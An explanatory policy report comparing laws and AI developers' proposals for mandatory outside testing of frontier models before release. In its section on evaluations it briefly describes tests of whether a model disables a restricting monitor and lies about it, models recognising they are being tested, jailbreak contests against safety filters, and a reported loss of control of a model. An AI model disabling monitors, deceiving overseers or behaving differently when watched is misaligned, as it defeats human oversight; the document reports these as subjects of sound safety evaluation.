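# AI developers' positions on mandatory pre-deployment testing, and whether they hold under competition

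## What is pre-deployment testing, and what does the law already require?

Pre-deployment testing means measuring what an AI model can do, and how well its safeguards hold, before customers or the public can use it. The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies build them, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For most of the industry's history, these companies chose their own tests and judged their own results. In mid-2026 the heads of all three published plans under which outsiders would test the most capable models before release. How much such plans would change depends on what testing already happens and what the law already requires.

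### What the tests look for

Evaluators focus on four dangers. A model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, help someone make a biological weapon, escape its developer's control, or automate AI research and so bring about the other dangers sooner.

Evaluators usually test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with a hacking exercise. In Cybench, a set of 40 tasks that researchers at Stanford University took from hacking competitions in 2024, a model gets a vulnerable computer system and some tools, and must break in and retrieve a hidden string of text. Scoring is easy because the string is either right or wrong. Tasks of this size are now too easy for the best models, so evaluators also build imitation company networks in which an attack takes dozens of steps.

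Nobody can safely ask a model to make a pathogen, so biological tests mostly measure knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, many with a photograph. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities got about 22 per cent right; OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 per cent in April 2025. Troubleshooting on paper still differs from doing laboratory work, and only slow, expensive trials with human volunteers can show how much a model would help a beginner.

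Loss of control is harder to simulate. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, gives a model a goal and a set of files, including a note revealing that a monitoring program restricts what the model can do. The testers check whether the model turns the monitor off and whether it answers truthfully when asked about it. Models increasingly identify such scenarios as tests, so good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere.

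RE-Bench, from the Californian non-profit METR, measures a model's ability to automate research. It consists of seven research-engineering problems, such as making a piece of graphics-chip code run faster. METR compares the model's scores with those of 61 human experts who worked for eight hours at a time.

Safeguards need their own tests, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be capable of answering them. In 2024 Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a filter it had built, and 183 people spent up to two months looking for a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards. The goal was a single jailbreak that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. None of them found one, but one participant did when Anthropic ran a public version in February 2025.

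The two kinds of test require different versions of the same model. An evaluator who sees only the version with safeguards can conclude that the model is unable to do something when it is only refusing. So developers often give government testers models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the US standards agency. Developers publish their results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. A separate document, the safety framework, states in advance which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

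### Four choices inside the word "mandatory"

A call for "mandatory testing" leaves four matters open.

1. **Who tests.** It may be the developer, an independent evaluator or a government. An outsider may also do something short of testing the model. A procedural audit checks whether a company followed its own written safety process, while a substantive audit checks the model and its safeguards against an outside standard. A company with a lax process can pass a procedural audit and still have a dangerous model.
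2. **When.** Testing can come before external deployment, which is release to customers or the public, or before internal deployment, which is use inside the company. It can also come on a fixed date each year, whatever the company happens to be releasing.
3. **Whether the developer must submit.** The duty may rest on a statute, on a contract or on goodwill.
4. **What follows from a bad result.** There may be no consequence at all, or a published report, or a fine. The strongest consequence is blocking power, the legal authority to stop a release or to order a released model restricted.

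Rules that seem similar differ on these points. For example, a law can require every developer to test its models but allow their release regardless of the results.

### Washington: testing by agreement

Congress has passed no law on testing frontier models. The main federal document is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury and the security agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other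 trusted partners", who would use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. The public launch could come later.

The government tests models early, but developers don't have to submit them, and the order attaches no consequence to a bad result. The order expressly states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. It is also narrow, because its threshold depends only on cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but highly capable in virology could fall outside it.

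The details of the framework are secret. On 4 August 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the terms. The administration completed the document that month but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disputes the word "voluntary", because in June the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market and then asked OpenAI to hold back a release. Conner (2026), who wrote that analysis, noted in October in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers. The charge of de facto licensing is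 serious, but it rests on what officials did, not on any power in the order.

Most of the government's experience with civilian model testing is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST within the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated the terms to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. NIST writes of "driving voluntary product improvements", and a company may still release a model unchanged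 after a bad result.

The executive order gives NIST only a supporting role. The Atlantic Council wants NIST's CAISI to lead the evaluations instead (*The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). The choice matters because intelligence agencies know most about cyberattack but are poorly placed to publish what they find.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models by agreement. It and its American counterpart jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before their release in late 2024. Microsoft signed an agreement with the British institute alongside its agreement with CAISI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

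### The states: publish, report, and soon submit to audit

In the United States, binding duties come from three state laws, but only California's SB 53 is in force as of December 2026. It has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training compute exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses "catastrophic risk," which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model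 without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws).

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, how it uses the results in deciding whether to deploy, and its approach to using third parties. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, including "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law sets no minimum, so a company that involved no third-party evaluators could satisfy that clause by saying so. The company may publish the summary at the same time as it releases the model, which gives outsiders no time to object before release.

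SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Giving a model to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment, so it does not itself trigger the law's publication duties.

The statute does little to stop a developer from releasing a model that tests badly. It sets no level of danger above which a developer must hold a model back. If a company's own framework promises not to release such a model, breaking that promise is a violation, so a company that promises less risks fewer penalties. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company under the heavier duties.

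*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, defends the general approach. It argues that companies should design the precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, and that public bodies should have the means to check. SB 53 plainly includes the companies' role. It provides less for public checking, because the state receives documents and incident reports but has no right under the Act to test a model itself.

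The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act dropped that prohibition. Its definitions, thresholds and structure now follow the same template as the California and Illinois laws, according to a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

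Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which goes further than the other two states' laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. Companies must publish redacted reports after each audit, according to the sponsor's own account (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

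According to Cooley (2026), another law firm, this moves regulation from documenting a safety process to demonstrating that the process works as intended. That is an improvement, but the audit is still mainly procedural. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and did what its framework promised. Audits are also yearly and not tied to releases, so a developer could release several models between audits.

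### The European Union: a duty to evaluate, with enforcement behind it

The EU's AI Act makes evaluation itself a legal duty. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave), and assess and reduce the risks they find. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

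The developer can do this testing itself. Companies may sign a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, as a way to show compliance. Signatories undertake to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the company has searched and found no one suitable. They also undertake to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time the model goes on the market.

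Providers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Under certain conditions, however, the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model or face a fine. This gives the EU a form of blocking power, though it would most likely be used after release.

### What no US law yet demands

No federal or state statute both requires outside testing of a frontier model before release and lets anyone block the release based on the results. The export controls of June 2026 showed that the federal government can pull a model from the market, but the developer had no statutory test to take beforehand and no published standard to meet.

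That was still the case on 4 December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three proposals in Congress that would change it. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations for testing. MONITOR would also require approval before a model's release. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

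*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators have a further draft. It would combine the power to block models with preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state laws, so it could override the duties that California, New York and Illinois have just written. A White House task force, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues report that the task force, not Congress, set this deadline.

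## What exactly have Anthropic, OpenAI and Google proposed?

By July 2026 the heads of the three companies seemed to agree on how to close this gap in US law. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their recent writings and reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release. Axios also quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing.

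The three companies have proposed different things. Anthropic's detailed framework centres on a periodic review, which may come months after a release. Under Google's near-term plan, developers would vouch for their own testing. OpenAI wants a compulsory government test before release, but the government could not use the result to block a release. Amodei and Hassabis have each also written a personal essay that goes further than their company's policy paper, which explains part of the confusion about the companies' positions.

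### Anthropic: an evaluator who reviews the company's reports

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, is the closest of these texts to a draft law. It would cover developers that build models requiring more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold matches the EU's. The financial threshold would exempt universities and most start-ups. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic expects that a threshold based on capabilities may have to replace the computing threshold as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

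A covered developer would have to test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would also have to publish a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it, and certify each year that the company has complied. It would have to publish a system card when it releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards, and report any serious safety incident to the agency within 15 days.

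The main document is a risk report, which the developer would publish at least every six months. It would describe what the company's models can do, how someone might misuse them, what the company has done about it and how much risk remains. It would cover every model offered to customers, plus any "substantially riskier" model that the company uses only internally. Anthropic's standard for the public version is that readers should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with access to everything the developer knows.

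Each developer would have to start "regularly" engaging at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the company's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review assessing the quality of the reasoning and the need for each redaction, and saying whether it agrees with the company about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential, but the company could not stop it from publishing criticism, including criticism of how the company behaved during the review.

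This goes well beyond the audit that Illinois will require, because the evaluator assesses the danger as well as the paperwork. But no clause makes a release depend on the evaluator's work. Anthropic mentions outsiders' access to models before deployment only when setting security rules for those who get it. The developer must finish its own tests by launch, since the system card reports them, but the independent opinion can come later.

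Enforcement has a firm part and an optional part. In the firm part, the agency could seek penalties from a developer that skips an evaluation, fails to publish a safety framework or hides an incident. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue, whereas California's have a fixed ceiling. Anthropic adds that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, and it offers lawmakers one possible design. In that design the agency could act when it finds any of four violations:

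1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

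The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. It could restrict models already in use only in extreme cases, so the model that produced the bad result would usually stay on the market. If lawmakers left out this optional part, developers would face penalties for skipping an evaluation but not for getting a bad result.

Anthropic also suggests three limits on the agency, which lawmakers could combine. They could require it to go to court for every remedy, with temporary measures allowed when a catastrophe is imminent. They could require it to treat equally capable models alike, with fast judicial review for developers that object. They could also require it to act only on the four violations, never on its own view of the risk. Under this third limit, if government scientists found a danger that the hired evaluator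 had missed, the agency could not act on their finding alone. It would have to show that the evaluator was unfit or rushed, unless the law had made the government the evaluator, which Anthropic would allow.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that the exception for imminent danger would stay narrow. In *AI #173*, he points out that in June the government forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market at 90 minutes' notice, citing an imminent risk that he thinks did not exist. The framework partly addresses this, because a temporary measure would lapse after a set period if no court upheld it, but a few weeks off the market could still cost a developer a great deal.

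Mowshowitz also objects that the proposals "entirely ignore" the development and use of models inside the company. That is too strong, because the risk reports must cover the riskier internal models and the evaluator reviews those reports. But a developer could still start using a new model internally without showing it to anyone first.

Anthropic would limit federal preemption of state laws more than the other two companies would. It argues that Congress should preempt state laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and then only state rules on the same narrow functions. Under its proposal, complying with the federal law would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

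### Amodei's essay asks for more

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, the Amodei essay published with the framework, is much blunter. Its model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Amodei argues that frontier models, "like airplanes", should have to go through technical testing and auditing, and that the government should ensure the release of a model that falls short is "blocked or reversed". Third parties would do the testing, whether a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also lists "pre-release testing of models" among the ideas that appeal to voters of both parties.

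Nothing in the framework requires a model to be certified before release, as a new type of airliner must be before delivery. Amodei writes that government "should have the power" to block or deter deployment. The framework sets out a range of options for this power and adds that policymakers could begin with something lighter. A summary page on the company's site, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, repeats that option and refers to authority to "block or deter". "Deter" is broad enough that a legislature could provide only for large fines and say that it had deterred dangerous releases.

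Axios reported that Amodei wanted an agency able to block a release "from Day 1", but his essay gives no starting date and the framework suggests a lighter start. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes inspections of models "before they ship" and presents the framework as the detailed version of the same demand, though the framework is weaker on timing. Legislative staff would draft from the framework, so it is the better guide to what Anthropic would accept as law.

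### OpenAI: a compulsory test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI had published its plan eight days earlier, on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is the only one of the three company papers that would legally require an outside test of a model before it goes to market. The test would take place in stages.

Under OpenAI's proposal, Congress would first make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, a permanent institution with its own legal authority, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the law would require "the most capable frontier models" to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. OpenAI gives no date for this requirement, does not say who would decide that CAISI was ready, and does not define the most capable models by computing power or any other measure. CAISI would examine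 a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk that remained given both. Congress would set separate thresholds for when an updated version needed a new evaluation.

CAISI would then recommend changes, but the developer could release the model without making them. OpenAI says the office's job is to "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". The developer would still have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

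The law would also limit the test by giving CAISI a deadline, whose length OpenAI does not specify. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

A bad result would put some pressure on a company through publicity and some through the courts, since OpenAI opposes any blanket protection from liability for severe harm. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. As worded, though, that rule requires only that an evaluation took place, whatever the result.

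The blueprint's other checks would follow a regular schedule. Large developers would hire an independent auditor each year, much as Illinois will require. Developers above certain capability thresholds would also undergo periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI had certified. These would cover security, internal monitoring, "highly capable internal deployments" and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. OpenAI's proposal would therefore give outsiders a more direct view of what happens inside a company than either rival's would, although the assessors could not halt anything either.

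In return, OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework is in place. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, warns that preemption could come first, removing the state laws before the federal system could work. Congress can preempt state laws in a sentence, while the evaluation methods, definitions and certified assessors would take years to build. OpenAI describes preemption and the federal framework as a package, but nothing in its text would stop Congress from enacting preemption first.

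The institute's other main criticism is that the testing requirement lapses if CAISI misses the deadline, so it binds companies only as far as CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. The institute also notes that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", on which several duties depend, and that CAISI would develop the missing measurements with the companies it was measuring. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to cover, government assessments might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

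There is a serious case for a test without a veto. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, argued that a civilian office doing mostly unclassified work is the best protection against testing that turns into licensing. Mowshowitz broadly liked the plan and thought a quick evaluation would help the companies. But if the result were "flashing red", he expects that the security agencies would step in whether or not the law allowed them to, and that the major companies would cooperate. The test would then have more force than the blueprint gives it, but officials would be improvising, as they did in June.

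OpenAI has not specified that part. On 15 July its chief global affairs officer restated the plan in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) and wrote that CAISI could shift the field towards "preventing harm before it occurs". An evaluator with no power over releases can prevent harm only if the developer takes its advice.

### Google: attestation first, model audits later

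Google's corporate paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) but leaves the testing of models to a later stage. FARO would be a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the industry and supervised by the government. The best-known example of such an organisation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FARO's board would mix independent directors with industry representatives, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could oversee it. Google argues that FARO could pay market salaries and so hire people who understand the technology.

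A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google considers computing power a poor measure of danger but accepts 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a placeholder until NIST or FARO writes a standard based on capabilities. That standard would cover help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not loss of control or automated research, which make up half of Anthropic's list.

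Under the near-term plan, each developer would publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would attest (formally state) to FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate testing standards. An independent auditor would carry out a procedural audit once a year. Google also supports early government access to models that have new capabilities in sensitive areas, as the June executive order provides. This access is the only part of the plan that would let outsiders examine a model before release, and it is voluntary under the order.

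Under Google's proposal, auditors would see only "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as model cards. The company could respond to their findings and propose corrections before they finalised the report, which would go to FARO in confidence. Google's reasons are to protect trade secrets and sensitive security findings. The second is a good reason, since a public account of a weakness can help an attacker. But an auditor who reads only a fixed set of company documents will struggle to find what those documents omit. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would have access to the models and the right to ask questions and to publish.

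It is unclear whether the audits would be compulsory. Google compares FARO to bodies that make binding rules, yet writes that developers "could" contract with auditors for now. Google's president of global affairs called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). Once FARO had adopted technical standards, developers "could be required" to submit their models to substantive audits, but Google gives no date for that stage. It also does not describe what FARO would do about a false attestation or a model that failed an audit.

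Critics have focused on who would run FARO. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026), who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, notes that the regulated companies would fund FARO, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. Google also wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", and Gondwe warns that a company's release schedule could come to be treated as the national interest. Gondwe proposes a board with a public-interest majority, legally required funding that is independently administered, limits on staff moving between FARO and the companies, and public summaries of audit findings with narrow exceptions. These changes would not prevent FARO from hiring good engineers, so Google could accept them without giving up its main argument for the model.

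Kent Walker answered similar doubts when the law scholar Kevin Frazier interviewed him on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). They discussed whether the plan was too timid after a recent incident, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which developers had lost control of a model. Walker said FARO would complement, not replace, testing by classified agencies and the national laboratories. When Frazier raised the suspicion that big technology companies wanted regulation that would shield them from competitors, Walker called such concerns "the right set of questions" and said FARO's designers should learn from earlier bodies about board composition and incentives. He did not commit Google to any particular safeguard.

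### Hassabis would have the outsiders test the model

Less than three weeks after Google's paper, Hassabis, the head of the company's AI laboratory, published a more demanding proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It also starts from FINRA and expects the industry to provide most of the money. But the new standards body would test the models themselves, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was at stake.

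The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. The assessments would cover cyberattacks, biology and other high-risk domains, and could include tests for deception and for attempts to get around safeguards. The body would at first write its tests in consultation with the companies, then eventually build its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

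At the start, companies would voluntarily share models "up to 30 days before release". Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", the arrangement could quickly become formal, and a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The body could then block a release, and Hassabis also suggests that it could coordinate a slowdown in development if the situation became serious enough. The essay does not settle who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or what a company should do about a bad result while testing was still voluntary.

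Fortune (2026) reported the voluntary period as "at least 30 days", but Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would have complied. Fortune also called the idea politically astute, because the Trump administration has repeatedly said it does not want a licensing regime and might approve of a voluntary scheme at arm's length from government. Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

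Hassabis's essay and Google's paper are compatible, since both would eventually make checks on the models compulsory. In the near term, the paper proposes starting with attestations and document reviews, while Hassabis would have outsiders testing models within months.

### Altman's international forum

Altman proposed "a US-led international forum that establishes accepted standards" in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. The forum would also provide expert, impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he modelled it on global aviation rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear plants. The forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules.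 Altman wrote that it could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against unsafe racing.

SiliconANGLE identified enforcement as the open question, because inspectors can walk round an enrichment plant but can see little of what happens inside a data centre. The sanction that Altman does offer, loss of access, would hurt a country or company that needs someone else's models much more than a laboratory that builds its own. The idea had come up at a G7 summit in June, where the three companies' leaders met heads of government. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the governments to accept the executives' offer only if officials and civil society help to set the standards and the results are enforceable.

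Axios used this article to represent OpenAI's position and did not mention the June blueprint, so it could report that all three men wanted bodies able to "limit access to frontier systems deemed too dangerous". That fairly describes Altman's forum, but six weeks earlier OpenAI had expressly ruled out such a power for CAISI, the US body. Lehane presents federal legislation as the foundation for the international effort, so the two proposals are parts of one plan, but the weaker, domestic one would come first.

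### One company, two models

The differences are easier to see in a concrete case. Take a company that earns $2 billion a year, all of it from AI. It trains a smaller model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a larger one with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and plans to release each of them on 1 March. Assume that Congress has enacted each plan as written and that any start-up period is over. (California's present law would treat only the larger model as a frontier model. The EU's would presume systemic risk in both.)

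Anthropic's framework covers both models because each exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the company earns more than $500 million. The company tests each model for the four risks and publishes a system card at launch if the model is materially more capable than its predecessors. If the company's risk reports are due in January and July, a model released in March is first covered in the July report, which the evaluator then reviews. The public could get the independent verdict more than four months after customers got the model. The evaluator might well look at the model sooner, but the framework does not require the company to wait for the review before release.

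Suppose the evaluator concludes that the larger model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. If lawmakers have adopted the optional powers, this is the fourth violation. The agency can seek a fine and delay the company's next covered model until the company fixes the problem. It can restrict the larger model itself only in an extreme case.

**OpenAI's blueprint gives no numerical threshold.** It treats the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the foundation for a federal one, so Congress might borrow their threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for the general duties. The law would then cover the larger model but not the smaller one, and the company, with revenue of $2 billion, would need a yearly audit. The larger model would also need a CAISI evaluation only if it ranked among "the most capable", which could be a much higher threshold.

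If it did, the company would have to submit the model early enough for CAISI to finish by 1 March. CAISI might find that the model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, and recommend stronger filters. The company could then add the filters, or it could publish the finding, explain why it disagrees and launch on 1 March anyway. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could launch without a finding to publish.

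Under Google's near-term plan, the smaller model triggers no requirements because it is below the placeholder threshold. Developing the larger one makes the company a member of FARO, regardless of its revenue. Before 1 March, the company attests that it has followed its own framework. During the year, an auditor reads the standard documents to check whether the attestation was true. If it was not, the company can propose corrections, and FARO receives a confidential report.

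Under Hassabis's plan, a model would count if it scored above the thresholds, whatever its computing figures or the company's revenue. The smaller model could therefore count if it were unusually efficient, even if the larger one scored too low. In the voluntary stage, the company could share a qualifying model at any time from 30 January, or choose not to share it. In the compulsory stage, a model that failed would not go on sale in the United States on 1 March or later until it passed.

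The company might never release the larger model and instead give it only to its own researchers, who would use it to build the next one. Under Anthropic's framework, the next risk report would then cover the model if it was substantially riskier than the models on sale. OpenAI's periodic assessments would cover it if the company was above the capability thresholds. Google's attestation and Hassabis's review both depend on a release, so neither would take place, although Google's yearly audit could cover internal use to the extent that the company's own framework did. None of these plans would require the company to show the model to an outsider before using it, but the SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, would.

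### The four choices side by side

The table leaves out Altman's forum, because that proposal concerns international standards and access and does not lay down a testing procedure.

| Proposal | Who tests | When | Must the developer submit? | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, framework | The developer, then an independent evaluator with access to the models | Developer by launch; evaluator "regularly", with no link to a release | Yes, by law | Optional powers: fines, a ban on further models, and limits on existing models in extreme cases |
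| Amodei, essay | A government agency or authorised private testers | Before release, on the aviation model | Yes, by law | Government can block or reverse the release |
| OpenAI, blueprint | CAISI; also yearly auditors and certified assessors | CAISI before public release, within a deadline; the others periodically | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | CAISI recommends changes; the developer publishes its response and may release |
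| Google, near term | The developer; an auditor checks documents | Attestation before release; audit once a year | Unclear: Google calls the audits voluntary | A plan for corrections and a confidential report to FARO |
| Google, later | Independent auditors examine the model | No timing given | Possibly: developers "could be required" to | Not specified |
| Hassabis, first stage | Industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release | No | Not specified |
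| Hassabis, second stage | The same body | Before release | Yes, for sale in the US | The developer cannot deploy the model in the US until it passes |

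## Which developers reject or qualify mandatory testing before release?

Outside these three companies, support for mandatory testing is less consistent. Meta opposes a fixed review before release and has proposed an alternative. Elon Musk wants the tests but would have rival companies run them. Microsoft agrees that someone should assess frontier models before release. Amazon and Nvidia have campaigned for open models without taking a clear position on testing. Smaller companies such as Cohere object to who is writing the rules.

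### Meta would show the government unfinished models

Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg set out the company's position in *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026. His main fear is that too few people will control AI. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks: if everyone has the best models, defenders will use them to repair their systems. On this view, keeping a capable model from the public is itself dangerous.

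The argument works better for software than for biology. A software company can send out a repair within hours, but a vaccine takes months to make and deliver, and a single attacker could do great harm in the meantime. For biology, Zuckerberg recommends controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. He would change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", whereas testing before release is meant to find the danger before any such examples exist.

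His other argument is that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put US leadership at risk, because foreign rivals copy innovations within months and even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable." A month's review would use up half of that lead, but only if it added a full month to the schedule. Developers already spend time testing a model and building its safeguards after training, and outsiders could work alongside them. A company could also use the finished model in its own research while it waited for permission to sell it, so the country's technical lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay.

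Zuckerberg concedes that when American companies are more than a few months ahead, taking more time "may lead to safer solutions", but he rejects a "rigid process and review timeline" for every model. Someone must then judge how long the lead is and whether a particular model needs more time, and he gives the government no power to require that time.

Developers would give the government "intermediate training checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training) instead of having the model reviewed at release. They would also lend engineers to help agencies find and repair weaknesses in critical systems.

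Officials could learn a good deal from testing a late checkpoint. By that stage a model has absorbed much of the knowledge in its training text, so testers could ask it about virology or see whether it finds flaws in software. It would probably have few safeguards, which suits this kind of test. The government could also start repairs before the model was finished.

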